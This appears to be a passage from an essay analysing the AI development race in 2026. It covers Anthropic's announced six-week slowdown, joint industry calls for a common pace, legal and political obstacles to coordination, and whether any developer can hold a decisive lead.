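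Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. The company said it would extend the delay if its security was still not good enough in January.

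Smaller-scale research continued, so Anthropic would lose somewhat less than six weeks. It had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, so it could wait. Even so, a developer that believed a six-week lead would be decisive would not have announced such a delay. The NBER model predicts that rivals will slow down in response to a credible commitment. OpenAI replied the same day with a proposal for shared limits, which supports that prediction much less than a matching delay would have.

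### Calls for a common pace

In early September, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 12 September, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

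Race models predict that developers will warn about AI's risks while still racing, since none wants to slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may support industry-wide rules because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, so concern for the public need not be their only motive. In its November essay, OpenAI asked for common standards so that companies that spend longer on testing don't lose out to faster rivals.

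Developers with other motives would make the same calls. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of new rules more easily than small ones. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he hasn't said where that line should be. A longer Chinese version of the UA.News article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would help the developers by making it easier for investors to see how they will become profitable.

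Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that any developer could, in theory, slow down alone. They list competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and opposition from Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. The law may be another obstacle, because a private agreement to slow down could count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. By the end of November, eleven weeks after the September endorsements, Congress had passed no new law to set a common pace. Trump had said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because he wanted to keep its lead over China.

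### One prize or several?

So far, no AI developer has kept a decisive lead. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests. Anthropic's early lead over OpenAI in spending by businesses had disappeared by September 2026. Customers evidently switch or split their spending when a rival catches up. These shifts fit Amodei's remark that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

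Investors have also put a high value on the company in second place. OpenAI had less revenue than Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 and was still losing money, yet investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in its latest fundraising, compared with about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic when it listed its shares. These valuations don't rule out a single winner, because an investor who gave each company a 50% chance of winning a $3 trillion prize would value each at $1.5 trillion.

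AI companies may also be in what Askell and colleagues call a perpetual race, in which they try to stay ahead of each other without reaching a final goal. Being first with any one model would then be worth less, but companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially when they are close together. Research that Askell and colleagues cite finds that such races tend to end with one dominant leader, which has less need to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. Close competition is therefore good evidence that no company has won permanently so far, but it doesn't mean that developers are under little pressure.

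*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that developers and governments may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, correcting the belief would reduce the pressure to race even if no rule changed. But evidence from past models can't show what would happen if AI began to do most of the work of improving itself, because a lead of a few weeks might then grow instead of disappearing. Because of this possibility, Anthropic has introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.
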